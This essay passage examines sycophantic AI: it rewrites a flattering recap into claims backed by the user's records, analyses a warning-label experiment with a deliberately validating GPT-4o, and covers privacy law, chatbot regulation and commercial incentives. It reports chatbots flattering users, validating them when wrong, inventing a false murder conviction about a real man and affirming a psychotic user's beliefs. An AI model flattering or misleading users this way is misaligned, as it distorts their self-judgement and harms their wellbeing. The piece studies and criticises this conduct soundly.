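A recap can be less flattering and easier to check if it names the facts behind each claim, marks guesses and jokes, invites corrections and praises specific work instead of the person. Here is an invented example of a recap that does none of this:

"You're a natural storyteller, and your stories move people. This year you had the courage to step into leadership, and your curiosity inspired the people around you."

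Suppose the system's records contain only three relevant facts about a user. The user spent eleven chats on a letter asking for donations to a school library, rewriting the opening four times and cutting the text from 900 words to 400. In one of those chats they wrote, "I hate asking people for money." They also asked about Roman roads in six chats in October.

| Original claim | What the records support | Rewritten version |
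|---|---|---|
| A born storyteller with a rare gift for moving people | Four openings and a shorter letter, but nothing about how readers reacted | "You rewrote the opening of your library letter four times and cut it from 900 words to 400. The final version makes its request in the first sentence." |
| Fearlessly stepped into leadership | One remark about hating to ask for money, and nothing about leading anyone | "You wrote that you hate asking people for money, but you finished the letter. Your chats don't show whether you sent it." |
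| Boundless curiosity | Six chats about Roman roads | "You asked about Roman roads six times in October. My guess is that you enjoy the subject, but you may have been helping someone with homework. Is the guess right?" |
| Inspired everyone around you | Nothing | (Cut) |

The new version still contains some praise, because cutting a letter by more than half and finishing an unpleasant job are both achievements. But it praises things the user did and can remember doing, which seemed the safer kind of praise in research on children. It is unclear whether this also holds for adults reading a recap.

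If the user replies that the six chats about Roman roads were for their son's homework, the system should store that correction with the chats. Editing only the recap would leave the chats in the record without an explanation, and next year's recap could repeat the same guess.

Jokes and stories need a different kind of marking. An award such as "Most Likely to Argue with a Roman Surveyor" is obviously a joke, though a short label would do no harm. In a storybook, the last page could tell the child which parts are real, with a note such as "The dragon is made up, but Hannah's frog costume is real." Parents could then talk about what the real Hannah did without presenting the heroine's bravery as a fact about her.

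The best evidence for this approach is that employees often rejected a system's ratings of them when they could see the excerpts behind those ratings. The AI that wrote the memoir also invented less when it worked from records, though it still invented some things. But no experiment has given people flattering and rewritten versions of the same recap and compared how they rated themselves afterwards.

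The rewritten version could even be more persuasive than the original. Most readers know that "boundless curiosity" is a stock compliment, but a sentence with dates and word counts seems carefully researched. The system also still selects which facts to mention. If someone finished one letter and abandoned five, an accurate sentence about the finished letter could still mislead them. A fair recap would include the other five, or at least explain how the system selected its examples.

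### Do warning labels help?

Adding a warning takes less work than retraining a model or rewriting its output. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* tested three warning labels on 2,610 people. Each participant spent eight turns discussing a real quarrel of their own with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the participant had done as reasonable and justified. The label stayed in a banner above the chat throughout, except in one group that saw no label.

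The mildest label read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. The table shows, in standard deviations, how each group differed from the group without a label. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Measure | "This chatbot is AI" | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
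|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's ethics and sincerity | No significant change | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| How objective it seemed | No significant change | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Likelihood of using it again | No significant change | −0.15* | −0.11* |
| Feeling understood and cared for | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Feeling in the right about the quarrel | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
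| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The researchers conclude that the two explicit warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but did not reliably reduce its influence on them. The first finding is clear, but the second is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The warnings lowered people's sense of being in the right nearly as much as they lowered the chatbot's apparent objectivity (by 0.09 and 0.11 for the strongest label). Only the drop in apparent objectivity was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two effects differ.

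The researchers decided in advance that an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter. The strongest label may have reduced people's sense of being in the right by as much as 0.20, so a useful effect on that measure remains possible. A useful effect on willingness to repair the relationship is unlikely, because the strongest label could plausibly have increased it by 0.09 at most.

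In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people who talked to an approving chatbot felt more in the right than people who talked to a disapproving one, by 1.04 points out of 7. If the standard deviation of these ratings is about 1.5 points, a reduction of 0.20 standard deviations is 0.3 points, so at best the strongest warning would cancel less than a third of that difference.

Several things could explain why the warnings did so little. People felt just as understood and cared for with a warning above the chat as without one, and that feeling may be what persuades them. They may also have thought the warning applied to other users, since people tend to believe that others are more easily influenced than themselves. Other work suggests that a warning can make people feel they understand a system, and then rely on it more. None of these explanations has been tested with these warnings, but the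 first fits older advertising research, in which flattery kept influencing people who recognised it as insincere.

The failure of the mildest label, a banner identifying the chatbot as an AI system, is the least surprising result, because participants had signed up to talk to one and already knew this. Such a banner may still be useful where people could mistake a chatbot for a person, but there is no evidence that it protects users against flattery.

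A general warning also doesn't help people decide which claims to doubt. Someone who reads "this chatbot may agree with you" above a recap still has to work out whether "natural leader" is an exaggeration. A note beside that phrase, such as "based on two chats about a school fundraiser", would give them a specific reason to doubt it. Nobody has tested notes like this on descriptions of the reader, and the results for general warnings are a good reason to test such notes before relying on them.

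### Correction rights, age limits and chatbot laws

Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right to have an organisation correct inaccurate personal data about them without undue delay. They can also have incomplete data completed, for instance by adding a statement. A separate article requires organisations to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate.

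The privacy group noyb tested how this applies to chatbots in March 2025, when it filed a complaint with the data protection authority in Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. A Norwegian man had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. None of this was true, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The answer is an extreme example of the mix of real and invented details that the audit of an AI-written memoir found.

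The complaint asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output, adjust its model and pay a fine. By then ChatGPT had begun to search the web when people asked about individuals, and it had stopped calling the man a murderer. noyb argued that this wasn't enough because the false information might still be in the model. A company can easily edit a stored note that says "has two sons", but a model generates each answer afresh, so there may be no single record to correct. The complaint is an advocacy group's interpretation of the law, not a ruling.

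Descriptions of character are harder to correct than facts. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data. But it said candidates couldn't correct wrong answers after the exam, because accuracy depends on what the data are for. By the same reasoning, a user could probably make a company correct their job title, but an AI's statement that "you can be impatient" may count as an opinion. The user might only be able to demand that the company add a note saying they disagree.

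Correction rights also depend on someone wanting a correction. Unlike the Norwegian man, someone whose recap wrongly calls them a visionary has little reason to complain and may not notice the mistake. The law therefore offers the least protection against flattering errors.

Children depend on adults to object to AI-generated content about them, but sometimes one of those adults made it. If a grandparent makes an AI storybook about a child, a parent who dislikes it probably can't use the GDPR against the grandparent, because the law doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities. The GDPR still covers the company that processes the child's photo.

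Age limits don't solve this problem either. They restrict who can use an account with a storybook tool such as Google's, but an adult can still make a book with a three-year-old as the hero and read it to them. To protect the child, a company would have to set rules for the content, such as avoiding exaggerated praise when the hero is a real child. It could also ask the adult for the listener's age. No one has published a test of whether such rules would help.

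Laws on manipulation and companion chatbots cover little of this content. The EU's AI Act bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An overly generous summary of a user falls far short of that threshold. A chatbot that tells a man with psychosis that he is enlightened and needn't take his medication comes closer, but a regulator would still have to show that a manipulative technique was responsible, rather than just a bad answer.

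California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI system if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break. The law doesn't restrict flattery, and its basic notice resembles the label that had no detectable effect in the experiment. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* also cites a New York bill, S9051B, that would ban companion features considered unsafe for minors. Such a ban would at least change what the system does instead of relying on users to resist it, as a notice does.

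According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update to the Model Spec clarified how its models should relate to teenagers and handle false or unsupported premises. The guidance on premises matters for grandiose beliefs because a user can build such a belief into a question, for example by asking how to carry out their divine mission.

### Would less flattering chatbots lose users?

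A common objection is that a company that makes its chatbot less flattering will lose customers to one that doesn't. People in several experiments did prefer chatbots that approved of them, and Iyer concludes that companies must choose between engaging chatbots and less engaging ones that may be healthier. The explicit warning labels also made people slightly less likely to want to use the chatbot again, so a company that adopted them voluntarily would make its product a little less appealing without clearly protecting anyone.

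However, a preference during one conversation may not last. OpenAI's April 2025 update did well in trials with users, but the company had to withdraw it after complaints, and acknowledged that sycophantic conversations can be unsettling and cause distress. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also liked the extra-sycophantic chatbot less than the standard one. Companies may be able to remove the most obvious flattery without displeasing many users, but they will find it harder to give up the milder approval that people like and don't notice.

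Some limits on personalization may not reduce user satisfaction. Rahman and colleagues found that people were about as willing to return to a chatbot that didn't use personal facts as to one that did. But each person had only one conversation, about investments, and people may miss a chatbot's memory more in daily life. Using personal facts also made the chatbot more influential, so a company that earns money by steering users' choices would have a reason to keep using them.

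In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits to optimising for users' benefit rather than for revenue or time spent on the site. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they don't see which versions of a model the company rejected or why. The promise would be easier to assess if OpenAI published the results of long trials, including how people rated themselves before and after.

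If companies do lose users when their models flatter less, a rule that applied to every company would remove the disadvantage. Regulators would first need a test for flattery that companies couldn't pass just by dropping stock phrases such as "great question". They could give a model the records of many invented users, ask it to describe each one, and count the favourable claims that the records don't support. A company could do well only by making its model's descriptions fit the records, though the descriptions could still be kind.
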